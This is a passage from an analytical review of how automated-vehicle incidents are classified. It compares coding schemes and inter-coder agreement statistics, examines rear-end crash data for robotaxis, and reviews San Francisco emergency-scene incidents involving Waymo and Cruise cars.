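In two entries, the remedies Tandon and colleagues propose don't match their use of the perception code. The first concerns testimony at a 2024 California hearing about an automated vehicle that blocked emergency vehicles responding to a mass shooting. They code it as control and planning, but recommend better detection of emergency vehicles. The second is the 2026 blockage on Nueces Street in Austin, also after a mass shooting. They code it as perception and planning, but recommend yielding to authority, planning a corridor for emergency vehicles and giving responders a way to communicate with the car. There may be good reasons for these choices, but the survey sets out no rule for assigning the codes, so a reader can't check them.

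### One incident, several codes

Waymo says its car yielded to an ambulance partway through a U-turn on Nueces Street. This account is useful for comparing the coding schemes. Of the codes below, only the one from Tandon and colleagues was published. The others come from applying each scheme's definitions to Waymo's account.

| Scheme | Code for Nueces Street | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Planning | Failure to give priority to another road user |
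| Reed | Decision | The system had the information and chose a poor action |
| Tandon and colleagues | Perception and planning | The survey's own code |
| Fu and colleagues | Counter-intuitive motion plan | Conduct judged against human intuition |
| Working test | Expectation failure | The car had detected an ambulance and still blocked the road |

If the log showed that the car had recognized the ambulance it blocked but expected it to turn down a side street, the failure would be a prediction problem in Khan and colleagues' typology and a perception error in Reed's. Under the working test, it would still be an expectation failure, because the car had correctly identified everything in front of it. If the log showed that the car had never detected the ambulance behind the one it yielded to, the classification might change to perception error. Without the log, the classification depends on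 the accuracy of Waymo's account.

These differences matter when someone compares totals. A rise in "perception errors" under Reed's scheme could come entirely from poor forecasts of what other drivers will do, and a reader who took the label literally might recommend better cameras.

### Is reading a signal a kind of seeing?

The working test relies on a distinction between detecting a thing and knowing what it requires. A critic could object that this distinction is artificial, because a flare matters to a driver only as a sign that the lane is closed, and an officer's raised palm only as an order to stop. On this view, a car that drives past the palm has failed to perceive a stop signal, so the apparent social failure is a perception error involving an object that is hard to perceive.

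Much of the technical literature supports the critic's view. Fu and colleagues list recognizing a traffic operator, along with signs and lights, under the perception module. Tandon and colleagues discuss officers' gestures under "human-interactive perception" and cite a neural network that recognized traffic controllers' gestures almost 97 percent of the time in controlled conditions. NHTSA also grouped detection with response when it called the inability to "detect and appropriately respond" to emergency scenes a functional insufficiency, according to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026).

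A recent recall shows why the objection matters. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, in part because they had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes the problem as occurring at intersections where people direct traffic by hand. "Failed to stay stopped" fits several explanations. A car that stops and then sets off again may have lost track of the officer, taken a change of gesture as permission to go, or recognized the order but given more weight to a green light.

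One way to defend the distinction is to imagine a visitor with excellent eyesight who has never driven or seen a road closure. The visitor could report the flare as a red flame burning on the pavement in the left lane, 30 meters ahead. That detection is complete, but the visitor doesn't know that drivers must not enter a lane with a flare in it, and sharper eyesight would not supply that knowledge. The same holds for a fire hose across the road, a row of cones or the stop arm on a school bus.

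Engineers already use a similar distinction. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) explains that ISO 21448, an international standard on the safety of automated functions, divides functional insufficiencies into those of specification and those of performance. The specification is insufficient if nobody specified that a flare closes a lane, while the performance is insufficient if the developers did specify it but the camera misses flares in heavy rain. The match isn't exact, because a planner can also perform badly on a well-specified task, but the remedies differ in the same way. The missing specification calls for a new rule or new training in how to respond, and the missed flare calls for better sensing.

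Fu and colleagues' scheme also partly supports the defense. They judge each kind of insufficiency against one of three standards: ground truth, traffic rules or human intuition. Missing an object is an error by ground truth, because the object was there. Misreading a traffic operator is an error by traffic rules, even though they assign it to the perception module. So the same part of the software can make two kinds of mistake, and an observer needs different knowledge to spot each. To find missed objects, Fu and colleagues compared road videos with the car's display of what it had detected. An observer could not tell from that kind of display alone whether the car had correctly interpreted an officer's directions.

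With hand signals, the line between a perception error and an expectation failure sometimes depends on how engineers designed the system. An observer might describe an officer's arm as extended, palm down, moving up and down, without interpreting it. A developer is more likely to train the system to output a label such as "officer signaling slow", which includes the meaning. Another developer might have perception output only the position of the arm and leave the planner to interpret it. If both cars then ignore the officer, the same mistake could be a perception error at one company and an expectation failure at the other.

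Mistakes about who has the authority to direct traffic are also hard to classify, because judging authority requires both sight and social knowledge. A passerby's wave lacks the force of an officer's. A uniform is visible, but a man in a reflective vest may be a road worker with the power to direct traffic or a cyclist who has stopped to help. Tandon and colleagues suggest that systems estimate their confidence in the gesture separately from their confidence that the person has the authority to make it. This is sensible and would leave a record of which judgment went wrong, but a mistake about authority could still be either a perception error or an expectation failure.

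A system that runs from camera to steering through a single neural network may have no list of labeled objects, in which case the test has nothing to imagine corrected. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) reports that even with separate modules, engineers struggle to connect a failure to one module's output at a particular moment. Those engineers have far more data than a member of the public with a two-sentence narrative.

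The test works reasonably well for flares, cones, hoses and stop arms when there is evidence that the system detected them. The cause of an incident involving hand signals should usually stay undetermined unless the company discloses how the system labeled the person and the gesture. This will leave many incidents without an assigned cause, but the table will be more accurate than if every cause were filled in.

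### Whether two readers would agree

If the classification takes judgment, two people may classify the same report differently. Researchers call such people coders, and they can measure how far the coders agree. The obvious measure is the share of reports that both put in the same category, but some of that agreement would happen even if neither had read a word. Kappa is a statistic that corrects for this:

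kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders read 100 reports and decide whether each is an expectation failure. They agree on 80, so observed agreement is 0.80. To find chance agreement, imagine that each coder tosses a fair coin for every report. Both would get heads a quarter of the time and tails a quarter of the time, so they would agree on half the reports, or 0.50. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

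A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, suggest that disagreement is often easier to think about. Here the coders disagreed on 20 reports, while coders tossing coins would have disagreed on about 50. The actual disagreement was 0.4 times what chance would produce, so kappa is again 1 − 0.4 = 0.60.

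The fair coin is only one way to define chance agreement. Cohen's kappa, which is widely used, instead calculates it from how often each coder uses each category. This makes a large difference when one category is rare. Suppose each coder labels only 10 of the 100 reports as expectation failures, and they still agree on 80. Chance agreement is now 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82, and kappa is about −0.11. The 20 disagreements account for all 20 expectation failure labels, so the coders never gave that label to the same report. All 80 agreements were on reports that both labeled as something else.

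*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the effect with data on dogs' eyes. Two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes, or 88 percent, but kappa was only 0.18 because nearly all the eyes fell into one category. When the researchers rearranged the data to balance the categories and kept the same 53 agreements, kappa rose to 0.77. They advise caution in comparing kappas between studies and call the usual cut-offs for "good" or "fair" agreement somewhat arbitrary. They also recommend looking at agreement on each category separately, which for the left eyes was 94 percent on the common category and 22 percent on the rare one.

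Expectation failures may be rare in a set of crash reports and common in a fire department's log of blocked engines. Because of that difference, two equally skilled coders could get a low kappa on the crash reports and a high one on the log. Anyone who uses the working test should therefore publish the full table of both coders' answers, including how often each chose "undetermined".

The existing schemes offer little evidence of this kind. Tandon and colleagues report no check on agreement. Khan and colleagues report how well language models reproduced their human labels, but not how well human coders agreed with each other. Given examples from 2022, the better model matched the human category for 95 percent of the 2023 reports, but for only 74 to 78 percent of distinct descriptions, each counted once. Much of the higher figure therefore came from frequently repeated phrases that the model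 categorized correctly. Some of the models' errors involved reports that humans had assigned to planning or prediction. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that this could mean the human coding was inconsistent or the categories overlapped too much.

Research on robots shows how well failures can be classified with better evidence. In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026), three reviewers independently assigned causes to 30 failed attempts by a robot, without knowing how the researchers had configured it. Their majority answer matched the original label in 27 cases. Most of the remaining disagreements were between closely related failures, such as placing an object badly and losing it while carrying it. The original labels drew on video, the planner's history and the simulator's record of the state of the robot and objects. Public reports on robotaxis rarely contain comparable evidence.

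Coders agree more easily when they do not have to infer a cause. In *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, an analysis for NHTSA, Wiacek (2026) sorted 1,493 crashes by what the vehicle was doing beforehand and the type of crash. A coder can usually read both from the report form, but neither shows why a stopped car stopped.

A high kappa would not prove that the coders were right either, because both usually read the same company-written narrative. If that narrative describes a controlled stop for a detected obstruction, both coders will probably accept that the system detected something, even if the company was mistaken.

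## Lawful driving that surprises other road users

The lack of a recorded reason for stopping matters most in rear-end crashes, where the car in front may have obeyed every traffic law and still surprised the driver behind. These are the most common crashes in the automated vehicle record, and researchers often read them as a sign that cautious software conflicts with how people customarily drive. The number of crashes makes the evidence for that reading look stronger than it is.

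### How a legal stop can end in a crash

Drivers react to the brake lights of the car ahead, but they also predict what it will do from what most drivers do in the same situation. When a light has just turned yellow, they may expect the car to go through. At a right turn on red, they may expect it to pause and then take the first reasonable gap. If an automated car brakes earlier or waits longer than that, the driver behind is already moving toward space the car still occupies.

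Suppose an automated car and the car behind it are both traveling at 25 miles an hour (11.18 meters per second), 15 meters apart. The light turns yellow, and the automated car brakes firmly, at 5 meters per second squared. It stops after 12.5 meters, so the driver behind has 27.5 meters in which to stop. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (Song, Chitturi and Noyce, 2021) cites an average brake reaction time of 1.13 seconds for car drivers. In that time the following car covers 12.6 meters. Braking at the same rate takes another 12.5 meters, so the car stops after 25.1 meters, with 2.4 meters to spare.

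Suppose the driver behind expected the automated car to go through the light, was checking the cross street, and so braked half a second later. That delay adds 5.6 meters to the stopping distance. The following car now needs 30.7 meters to stop but has only 27.5, so it hits the stationary automated car at about 13 miles an hour.

When both cars brake equally hard, their braking distances cancel out, and the gap that the second driver needs is simply:

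needed gap = speed × reaction time

This is 12.6 meters for the attentive driver and 18.2 meters for the surprised one. Softer braking by the car in front helps because the driver behind can brake harder than that car does. If the automated car had slowed at 3 meters per second squared, the surprised driver could still have stopped about 5 meters behind it.

Hesitation can cause a crash without any hard braking. In one narrative that Andriola, Chitturi and colleagues (2026) quote in *Road User-Automated Vehicle Expectancies, Interactions, and Safety*, a Waymo car set off at a green light and then stopped to yield to oncoming traffic. The car behind hit its bumper at about 5 miles an hour. At that speed a car closes a 2-meter gap in 0.9 seconds, less than the average reaction time, so a driver who has started to follow and looks away for a moment has almost no time to react.

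Whether the automated car has failed other road users in such cases depends on the kind of expectation. Drivership is based on what drivers ought to do, even if most do otherwise. A driver may well expect the car ahead to roll through a stop sign, but has little reason to complain if it stops. The driver has more reason to complain if a car starts across an intersection and then stops for no good reason, but still has a duty to leave enough room behind it.

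### What 970 California reports contain

Alam, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Patterns and Reporting Blind Spots*, analyzed 970 crash reports that companies filed with the California DMV. The reports with readable dates run from October 2014 to March 2026, and Waymo, Cruise and Zoox filed at least 805 of the total. Some of the crashes happened with a human in control, because California's form covered test cars whether or not the automated system was driving.

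The researchers used a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, to read the forms. They uploaded each form to a new ChatGPT conversation with 25 questions. The first was whether the automated car was responsible for the collision, and most of the others were about facts such as movement, lane, damage and weather. The model had to answer from a designated part of the form and return "NA" if its confidence was below 50 percent. For three questions, it searched online for details such as the number of lanes and how busy the street was likely to be. A separate program then sorted the answers into scenarios by fixed rules.

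| Scenario | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end crash with the automated car stopped | 266 | 27.4% |
| Other or ambiguous | 212 | 21.9% |
| Lateral conflict at an intersection | 180 | 18.6% |
| Lane change or merge | 156 | 16.1% |
| Curbside or parked vehicle | 116 | 12.0% |
| Pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | 17 | 1.8% |
| Turn across another vehicle's path | 14 | 1.4% |
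| Low-speed stop or obstruction | 9 | 0.9% |

The last row is the closest match to the obstructions that trouble fire departments, and it is tiny, as expected in a record that includes only collisions. A further breakdown covers 472 cases in which the automated car was stopped, and only 23 of them were classed as stops for "obstruction or uncertainty". Surprising stops could be more common than that count suggests, because 269 of the 472 were classed as "rear-end stopped", a label that doesn't give the reason for the stop.

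A language model assigned fault to the other road user in 804 reports (82.9 percent) and to the automated car in 136 (14.0 percent). It attributed 28 crashes to road or environmental conditions and classified two as unclear. Manufacturers wrote the reports, and Alam and colleagues warn against treating the model's classifications as the truth about who caused each crash.

A test in Jang (2026), *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, supports that warning. It used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to identify from federal crash narratives which vehicle had struck the other, with instructions to go by the point of contact and ignore fault. In 26 crashes, the form's data on contact areas showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle, but the model identified it as such in only seven. Jang concludes that the model drifted toward the operators' framing. The test used a different model and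 different forms, so it can't be used to correct the 82.9 percent, but it suggests that the figure is more likely too high than too low.

The forms also lack most of the data an analyst would need to reconstruct a rear-end crash. The stopping example above needed two speeds, a gap, a reaction time and two braking rates. The automated car's speed was missing from 75.6 percent of the extracted records, and the other vehicle's speed from 87.9 percent. Lane positions were missing about as often.

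Alam and colleagues summarize this unevenness with two scores from 0 to 1. The coarse context score, the share of broad facts they could recover, averaged 0.97. The fine context score, which covers details such as lane, speed, direction of travel and type of street, averaged 0.48. Some of that gap comes from their method, because the fine score includes facts that were never on the form, which the model had to find online. Data on how busy the street was, for example, were missing 77.8 percent of the time.

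The program also flagged the vehicles' movements as inconsistent in 686 reports, or 70.7 percent. It attributed 515 of these to a "within the report conflict or parser issue", which could mean that the company contradicted itself or that the software misread the form. Yet it rated the evidence for blame as strong in 97.2 percent of reports. The evidence seems unlikely to be that strong when most of the speeds are missing and the movements often conflict.

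Alam and colleagues suggest in their discussion that a stopped automated car may have behaved conservatively or legally while the driver behind did not expect the timing or extent of its braking. This is plausible, but the forms have no field for what the other driver expected, and the manufacturers that fill them in would rarely know.

### Setting the crashes beside human ones

A comparison with human drivers can at least show which crashes are specific to automated cars. Andriola and colleagues compared 555 crashes involving automated Waymo and Cruise cars up to 2023 with 39,270 human-driver crashes from a national sample of police reports. They limited the human-driver crashes to urban areas in western states.

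The researchers turned each crash into a sequence of events, such as "automated car turns right, stops, yields, other vehicle hits it". They then counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another, and grouped crashes whose sequences differed by only a few changes. This produced 13 clusters of automated-vehicle crashes and 16 of human-driven ones.

Crashes involving automated and human-driven cars differed most clearly in turns. When the automated car was turning right, 88.9 percent of the crashes were rear-end crashes, and when it was turning left, 83.3 percent were. In the matching human groups, most crashes were at an angle, typically with a vehicle arriving from another direction (60.7 percent for right turns and 68.9 percent for left). One would expect this pattern if automated cars wait for larger gaps in crossing traffic than human drivers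 do, and so avoid more of the vehicles in front of them but are hit by vehicles behind them.

Andriola and colleagues read sample narratives from these groups and concluded that hesitation had violated the expectations of the drivers behind. The two groups contain 76 of the 555 crashes, or about 14 percent, and not all of these necessarily involved such a surprise. The coding may also exaggerate the contrast between automated and human driving, because the automated sequences came from company narratives, which often mention yielding, while the human ones came from fixed federal codes.

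Rear-end crashes into a stopped vehicle made up a similar share of both datasets, so they are not specific to automation. Those into a vehicle that was still slowing made up a larger share of the automated set. Three clusters in the automated set had no counterpart in the human-driven set. In one, a human driver changes lanes in front of the automated car, the automated car slows, and a third vehicle hits it from behind. The report suggests this could be because the automated car brakes harder than the third driver expects. In another, both vehicles have stopped, often at a red light, and the one behind rolls forward into the automated car. The third consists mainly of sideswipes on narrow streets.

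*Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) names "expectations of certain behavior" and habitual violations as key causes of crashes. The study selected 322 California crashes that occurred in automated mode, but its causal analysis covered only 15 of them, all at intersections between vehicles traveling in different directions.

The method, called DREAM, works backward from what a driver did wrong, such as moving too early, to the misjudgments and habits behind it. Li and colleagues could apply it only to the human drivers, because the automated system's reasoning was hidden from them. Nine of the 15 crashes involved a human running a stop sign or a red light. Ten happened at night, and the researchers think those drivers may have expected little traffic, which is very different from expecting an automated car to behave like a human-driven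 one.

Li and colleagues had too little detail to trace the causes of rear-end crashes, so they looked for associations instead. In crashes where the automated car was stopped, the most common combination was that it was waiting at a traffic signal on the approach to an intersection. Turning right while yielding also appeared, but in fewer crashes. They suggest, without testing it, that an automated car's stop may not match what human drivers expect, and that the driver behind may be unable to keep up with its faster reactions.

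NHTSA's own review, Espeland's *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (2026), is broader and contains no causal claim. It covers the same 1,493 crashes that Wiacek sorted, from July 2021 through June 2025. Among the 1,437 crashes of light vehicles, 31 percent were rear-end crashes, 21 percent were sideswipes between vehicles traveling in the same direction, and 20 percent were mostly backing crashes.

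The other vehicle struck the automated car in 94 percent of the sideswipes and 95 percent of the backing crashes. Many of these crashes have little to do with braking. In one, a robotaxi had stopped at the curb, and its passenger opened a door into the path of a passing SUV. In another, a driver reversed out of a parking space into a robotaxi waiting for its rider. A human driver might have honked, pulled forward or told the passenger to wait, so a broken expectation may still have contributed, but the form doesn't show whether it did.

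### Why a high rear-end share proves little

In a 2026 letter to a Senate committee, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety reported that about 80 percent of Waymo's crashes were rear-end impacts, compared with about 30 percent nationally, according to The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026). A car that seldom causes crashes will have a high share of crashes that other people cause, even if it brakes smoothly, so the difference doesn't by itself show that Waymo's cars brake in ways that surprise people.

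The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, published *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which compares driverless Waymo cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. It counts only crashes serious enough to report to the police. Per mile, Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind 91 percent less often than human drivers did, were hit from behind 40 percent less often, and had 68 percent fewer crashes overall.

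In an invented city, human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, and in 15 of them another vehicle hits theirs from behind. If Waymo's crash reductions applied there, its cars would have 32 crashes over the same distance, and in nine of them another vehicle would hit the Waymo from behind. The share of such crashes would rise from 15 to 28 percent even though their number had fallen.

Jang avoids the need for mileage data by comparing how often vehicles strike and are struck in rear-end crashes. In human rear-end crashes, there is one striking vehicle for each struck one, a ratio of 1. In the more serious rear-end crashes involving driverless cars, the ratio was 0.121, or about one crash as the striking vehicle for every eight as the struck one. This is consistent with careful driving, but Jang acknowledges that it is also consistent with a car braking so abruptly that other drivers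 keep hitting it.

To check whether braking style had distorted the ratio, Jang looked at whether the automated car was stationary at impact. In several other kinds of crash, it was stationary far more often than human-driven cars in the same position, but in rear-end crashes it was stationary less often (52 percent against 65 percent). Jang takes this as a sign that braking style did not distort the ratio. The check is not very strong, because a car hit while braking hard counts as moving.

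Older evidence, however, suggests that automated vehicles were hit from behind more often than cars with human drivers. *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates* (Goodall, 2021) used California reports from 2014 to March 2020, when the automated vehicles were prototypes with test drivers. Other vehicles hit them from behind 17.2 times per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 3.6, based on a study that recorded more than 3,500 people driving their own cars.

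Much of that difference may come from where the cars drove. The human rate rose to 6.6 in dense urban areas and 7.6 in business and industrial areas. Waymo, which then tested mainly around suburban Mountain View, had a rate of 10.4. Cruise, in downtown San Francisco, had a rate of 43.6, but Goodall had no good human baseline for minor crashes in a city that dense.

The more informative part of Goodall's study separates moving cars from stopped cars. Moving automated cars were hit at a rate of 8.4 per million miles, not significantly different from the rate for human-driven cars in urban or business areas. The rate for stopped automated cars was 8.9, compared with 1.8 for stopped human-driven cars in business areas. Goodall concluded that if the automated cars contributed to these crashes, it was more likely because of when and where they stopped than how hard they braked. This is the best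 evidence for surprising stops in the crash record, but it describes cars from before March 2020. Song and colleagues studied 168 California crashes from 2015 to 2019 and likewise found that the most representative pattern was a collision after the automated car had stopped.

The 2021 and 2026 results do not necessarily conflict. The software changed in between, and Goodall included bumps too slight for anyone to call the police, which Teoh and colleagues left out. Automated cars could have fewer serious rear-end crashes than human drivers but more minor ones. The rate may also vary between cities. According to ScienceBlog, a study of Waymo crashes through January 2025 found a slight increase in other vehicles hitting Waymo's cars from behind in Phoenix.

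Other drivers may also behave differently around automated cars. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) examines traffic recorded by Waymo's sensors. Human drivers who cut in front of a Waymo car left a median gap of 7.58 meters, compared with 9.57 meters in front of a human-driven car. The difference remained when the researchers matched the speeds. However, cut-ins at under 5 meters were less common in front of the Waymo cars.

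Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that some drivers may take advantage of a car they know will yield, while others may have learned that it brakes reliably. They also cite studies in which human drivers followed automated cars more closely than human-driven ones. In the stopping example, reducing the gap from 15 to 12 meters would cause a low-speed collision even if the following driver were attentive and the car in front braked the same way. The automated car would then be involved in more rear-end crashes because people trusted its driving, but the report form would look the same as if the car had surprised them.

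To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know the automated car's speed and braking in the seconds before each crash, the distance to the vehicle behind, and the system's recorded reason for stopping. They would also need the same measurements for human drivers at the same intersections. Crashes per stop would be a more useful rate than crashes per mile, since a robotaxi that picks up passengers all day may stop more often per mile than a commuter does. If automated cars had more rear-end crashes per stop than human drivers, despite similar braking and similar gaps behind them, the likely cause would be when or where they stopped.

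A software update could provide an even better test. If a company shortened how long its cars waited to turn and changed nothing else, a fall in minor rear-end crashes at those turns would be strong evidence that waiting had caused some of them. Companies have this data but mostly haven't made it public, and since the 2025 change to federal reporting, they no longer have to report many of the minor crashes that would matter most.

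### Friction without a crash

Lawful or harmless conduct can also annoy and obstruct people without causing a collision. *Entanglements and Unintended Consequences of Automated Vehicles* (Verstegen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) collects six incidents from news reports and social media, chosen as illustrations rather than as a representative sample. One took place in a parking lot reserved for Waymo cars in front of apartment buildings in San Francisco.

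Waymo issued an update to prevent collisions that made its cars honk at vehicles backing toward them, and the cars began honking at one another in a parking lot. A short honk in that situation is legal and sensible on a street, but in a lot full of robotaxis maneuvering around each other, it created a great deal of noise for residents. Another update stopped the honking in the lot but also led the cars to a nearby cul-de-sac, where they honked repeatedly.

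Under the working test, the honking looks like an expectation failure. The cars probably detected each other correctly, since they were honking at vehicles that were really there, so better detection would probably not have helped. The software lacked a way to determine whether a warning was worth the disturbance. Human drivers in a crowded lot would make eye contact, wave, or just wait, and they would know that people were living a few meters away.

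The second update shows why such failures are hard to fix one place at a time. The complaint was about honking in one lot, and the change addressed only that lot. A driver who understood why the neighbors were angry would not have kept honking around the corner. Verstegen and colleagues point out that one software change can affect many cars at once, so a small misjudgment that would be a nuisance from one driver can disturb a whole street.

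In a San Francisco prank, about 50 people ordered Waymo cars to the same dead-end street at the same time, and nobody got in. The cars reportedly waited around 10 minutes. Taxis normally wait for late passengers, but a human driver who found dozens of other empty taxis there would probably have guessed that something was wrong and left.

### Making robotaxis more assertive

If caution causes some rear-end crashes and much of the friction, manufacturers could make the cars more assertive. Li and colleagues recommend that manufacturers adjust how cautiously their cars drive to suit current traffic. They also propose that a car could move into free space ahead or beside it to avoid a vehicle approaching too fast from behind. They had not yet tested these changes in simulation.

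Ordinary safety tests can miss how cautiously a vehicle drives, so measuring caution is a useful first step. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) describes a test that scored Autoware, an open-source driving system, on both collisions and caution. In 120 runs behind a vehicle that set off, cruised and then stopped, Autoware never hit it. But Autoware always stopped at least 7.4 meters behind, and the test rates any gap over 5 meters as "Ultra-Conservative". It typically began braking with about 41 meters still to go. A driver behind who expected it to pull up close to the vehicle ahead at a red light would find it stopping well short.

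Developers can reduce this kind of caution in two ways. They can program the car to stay within the law but take smaller gaps, set off sooner or stop closer to the vehicle ahead, or they can program it to copy what human drivers do illegally. Goodall cites observers who noticed that automated cars came to a full stop at stop signs and before turning right on red. Drivers behind them may expect a rolling stop, and a developer can satisfy that expectation only by programming the car to break the law. A rolling stop would also make the car less predictable for a pedestrian who expects a full one.

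A car that lawfully turns left into a smaller gap may avoid being hit from behind but increase its risk of a crash with oncoming traffic. In Li and colleagues' data, 40 percent of the intersection crashes did at least moderate damage to the automated car, compared with about 17 percent of all the crashes. Jang found that the share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers. Some of that advantage may come from the hesitation that irritates people driving behind driverless vehicles.

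There is only indirect evidence here on what happened when cars became more assertive. Andriola and colleagues noticed that crashes during turns made up a smaller share of the total in the most recent years of their data, up to 2023, and thought better software might be the reason. Over the same period, the share of collisions with objects and sideswipes on narrow streets grew, and they suggested that more aggressive driving could be responsible.

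This is a guess, and it has the same weakness as the argument from rear-end crashes. When one share falls, others have to rise, even if nothing about those crashes has changed. The groups are also small, with about 41 crashes for objects and 11 for narrow streets. Many of the objects were potholes, manholes and debris, and more assertive driving wouldn't obviously make a car more likely to hit those. The report's text and table also contradict each other on which company accounts for most of the crashes in several groups, so the report cannot show whether one company's cars changed more than the other's.

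The study also did not count traffic violations, so it cannot show whether cars that hesitated less also broke more rules. Answering that would require comparing violations per mile before and after a known software change. California's new police notices could eventually provide some of the data on violations.

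## Emergency vehicles and emergency scenes

When a robotaxi hesitates in front of an ordinary car, the result is usually a few seconds' delay or a dented bumper. Delaying a fire engine can do much more harm. In *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders*, Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues (2023) told California regulators, on behalf of San Francisco's fire, police and transportation departments, that a fire can double in size in one minute.

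### What a driver has to do

A driver who meets an emergency crew has to notice the emergency, work out where the crew needs to go, clear that path, stay out of the scene and obey anyone directing traffic. Robotaxis have failed at each of these tasks. Most of the examples below come from San Francisco Fire Department reports that Mission Local (2023) summarized and involve Waymo or Cruise.

On August 17, 2023, a Cruise car entered an intersection on a green light and collided with a fire truck crossing against the red on its way to a call. The crash injured the robotaxi's passenger. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) reports that the truck had its lights, siren and horn on. Cruise's San Francisco manager said that the car identified the truck almost as soon as it came into view, but that buildings at that corner hide vehicles until they are very close (KQED,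 *Cruise Robotaxi Fleet Will Be Halved After 2 Crashes in San Francisco*). Human drivers often hear a siren before they see anything, and other people expect them to slow down and look for its source.

An emergency scene without a siren can be harder to notice. During a windstorm on March 21, 2023, two Cruise cars drove through caution tape, caught fallen transit wires on their roofs and kept going uphill until the tension in the wires stopped them. The wires were dead. Koopman and Widen suggest that a car could classify such tape as flimsy plastic that poses no collision threat. That classification would be accurate but would miss that the tape means "keep out".

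Drivers have to know something about how fire crews work to predict where a crew will need to go. On July 14, a Cruise car stopped near a burning, fully occupied apartment building at Post and Larkin streets, blocking both places where a fire truck could have raised its ladder. On August 5, a Waymo car stopped between a fire engine and a burning car, so firefighters had to carry a pressurized hose around it. Most drivers would keep out of the space between an engine and a fire, even though no sign or marking reserves it, because they know a hose has to go there.

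Automated vehicles failed to clear a path in several ways. On Palou Street on March 21, a Waymo car turned directly in front of an oncoming fire engine with its lights and siren on, then stopped and blocked it for about a minute. The same day on Dolores Street, another Waymo car edged to the right to let a fire truck pass, then turned sharply back and accelerated toward the truck's rear. The firefighter driving the truck sped up to get away from it.

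On May 4, a driverless car stopped in front of Station 36 and blocked a fire truck from leaving. Firefighters climbed out but could not move the car. After dispatchers canceled the call, the crew began backing the truck into the station, and the car drove off. The car may have been waiting for the truck to go first. A rule to stop for emergency vehicles causes a deadlock when the stopped car is blocking their way.

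Robotaxis also entered scenes where crews were already working. On January 24, a Cruise car "rapidly approached" firefighters at an outdoor fire and stopped on top of their hose, between them and their engine. Reaching an operator through the car's intercom took several minutes, and moving the car took several more.

Drivers also have a duty to obey people directing traffic. On June 12, a firefighter on foot was guiding an engine as it backed up along Lincoln Way. Human drivers stopped, but a Cruise car kept coming, and the firefighter had to get out of its way. Without that guidance, the engine hit an empty parked car.

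### San Francisco's log

The fire department first filed these events on its "Unusual Occurrence" form. In June 2023, it renamed the reports "Autonomous Vehicle Incident". It had 55 reports by August 8, most of them written since May. Koopman and Widen give a later total of 74. Understanding AI's *Do driverless cars have a first responder problem?* counted at least 68 incidents in the memos a Forbes reporter obtained, and described some as fairly innocuous.

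The log consisted of written staff reports of driverless cars interfering with the department's people, equipment or operations. Nicholson and colleagues sorted the reports into five categories: blocking the way to an emergency, blocking a fire station, touching or nearly touching people or equipment, intruding on an operation, and driving unpredictably near one. They did not give a count for each category. The categories describe what the crew experienced, so a car that failed to detect a hose and a car that detected it and kept driving would go into the same category.

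The city also kept a broader log of almost 600 incidents from June 2022 to June 2023, which included stalled cars and traffic violations unrelated to emergencies. Waymo and Cruise disputed that figure, according to SFist (2023). Mission Local (2023) noted that the city relied on reports from residents, transit operators and other city workers because neither company disclosed its own count, and that some of these reports were incomplete or duplicates.

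At a state hearing on August 7, 2023, Waymo said it had needed to send people to retrieve a stopped car 58 times, and that this took 10 minutes on average. In *San Francisco's Application to Rehear Resolution TL-19144* (City and County of San Francisco, 2023), city agencies objected that they could not tell when Waymo had started timing, and that Waymo had left out every car it moved without sending anyone. Cruise reported 177 retrievals between January 1 and July 18, including 26 with a passenger on board.

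The companies also pointed to the training they gave emergency workers. Waymo told the hearing that it had trained 2,500 of them, including more than 900 from San Francisco's police and fire departments. The city replied that this training did not address the current problems and that the cars and their remote advisors needed training instead. When the city and the companies reviewed a sample of incidents, both companies attributed some of the problems to errors by remote advisors.

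Darius Luttropp, the fire department's deputy chief of operations, asked for a way to take manual control of a stalled car, a way to talk to its operator without leaning through a window, and an automatic way to tell companies which areas to avoid. Firefighters did not usually carry phones on emergency calls, so a toll-free number was of little use to them. Waymo replied that its cars already allowed manual control. It said it was experimenting with audio that people outside the car could hear and working on an alert system for San Francisco like the one it had in Phoenix.

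Incidents later declined, but The Verge Today's *Driverless car chaos in SF is on the decline* attributes most of the drop to Cruise grounding its fleet after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The decline is therefore weak evidence that the remaining cars had become better at handling emergencies.

### Disputes over harm

The companies emphasized that nobody had reported an injury. Koopman and Widen also write that none of the fire department's 74 incidents definitively harmed anyone. However, one of those incidents was a collision with a fire truck, probably the August 17 crash that injured a passenger. Koopman and Widen's statement makes more sense if it refers to people whom a delay might have hurt.

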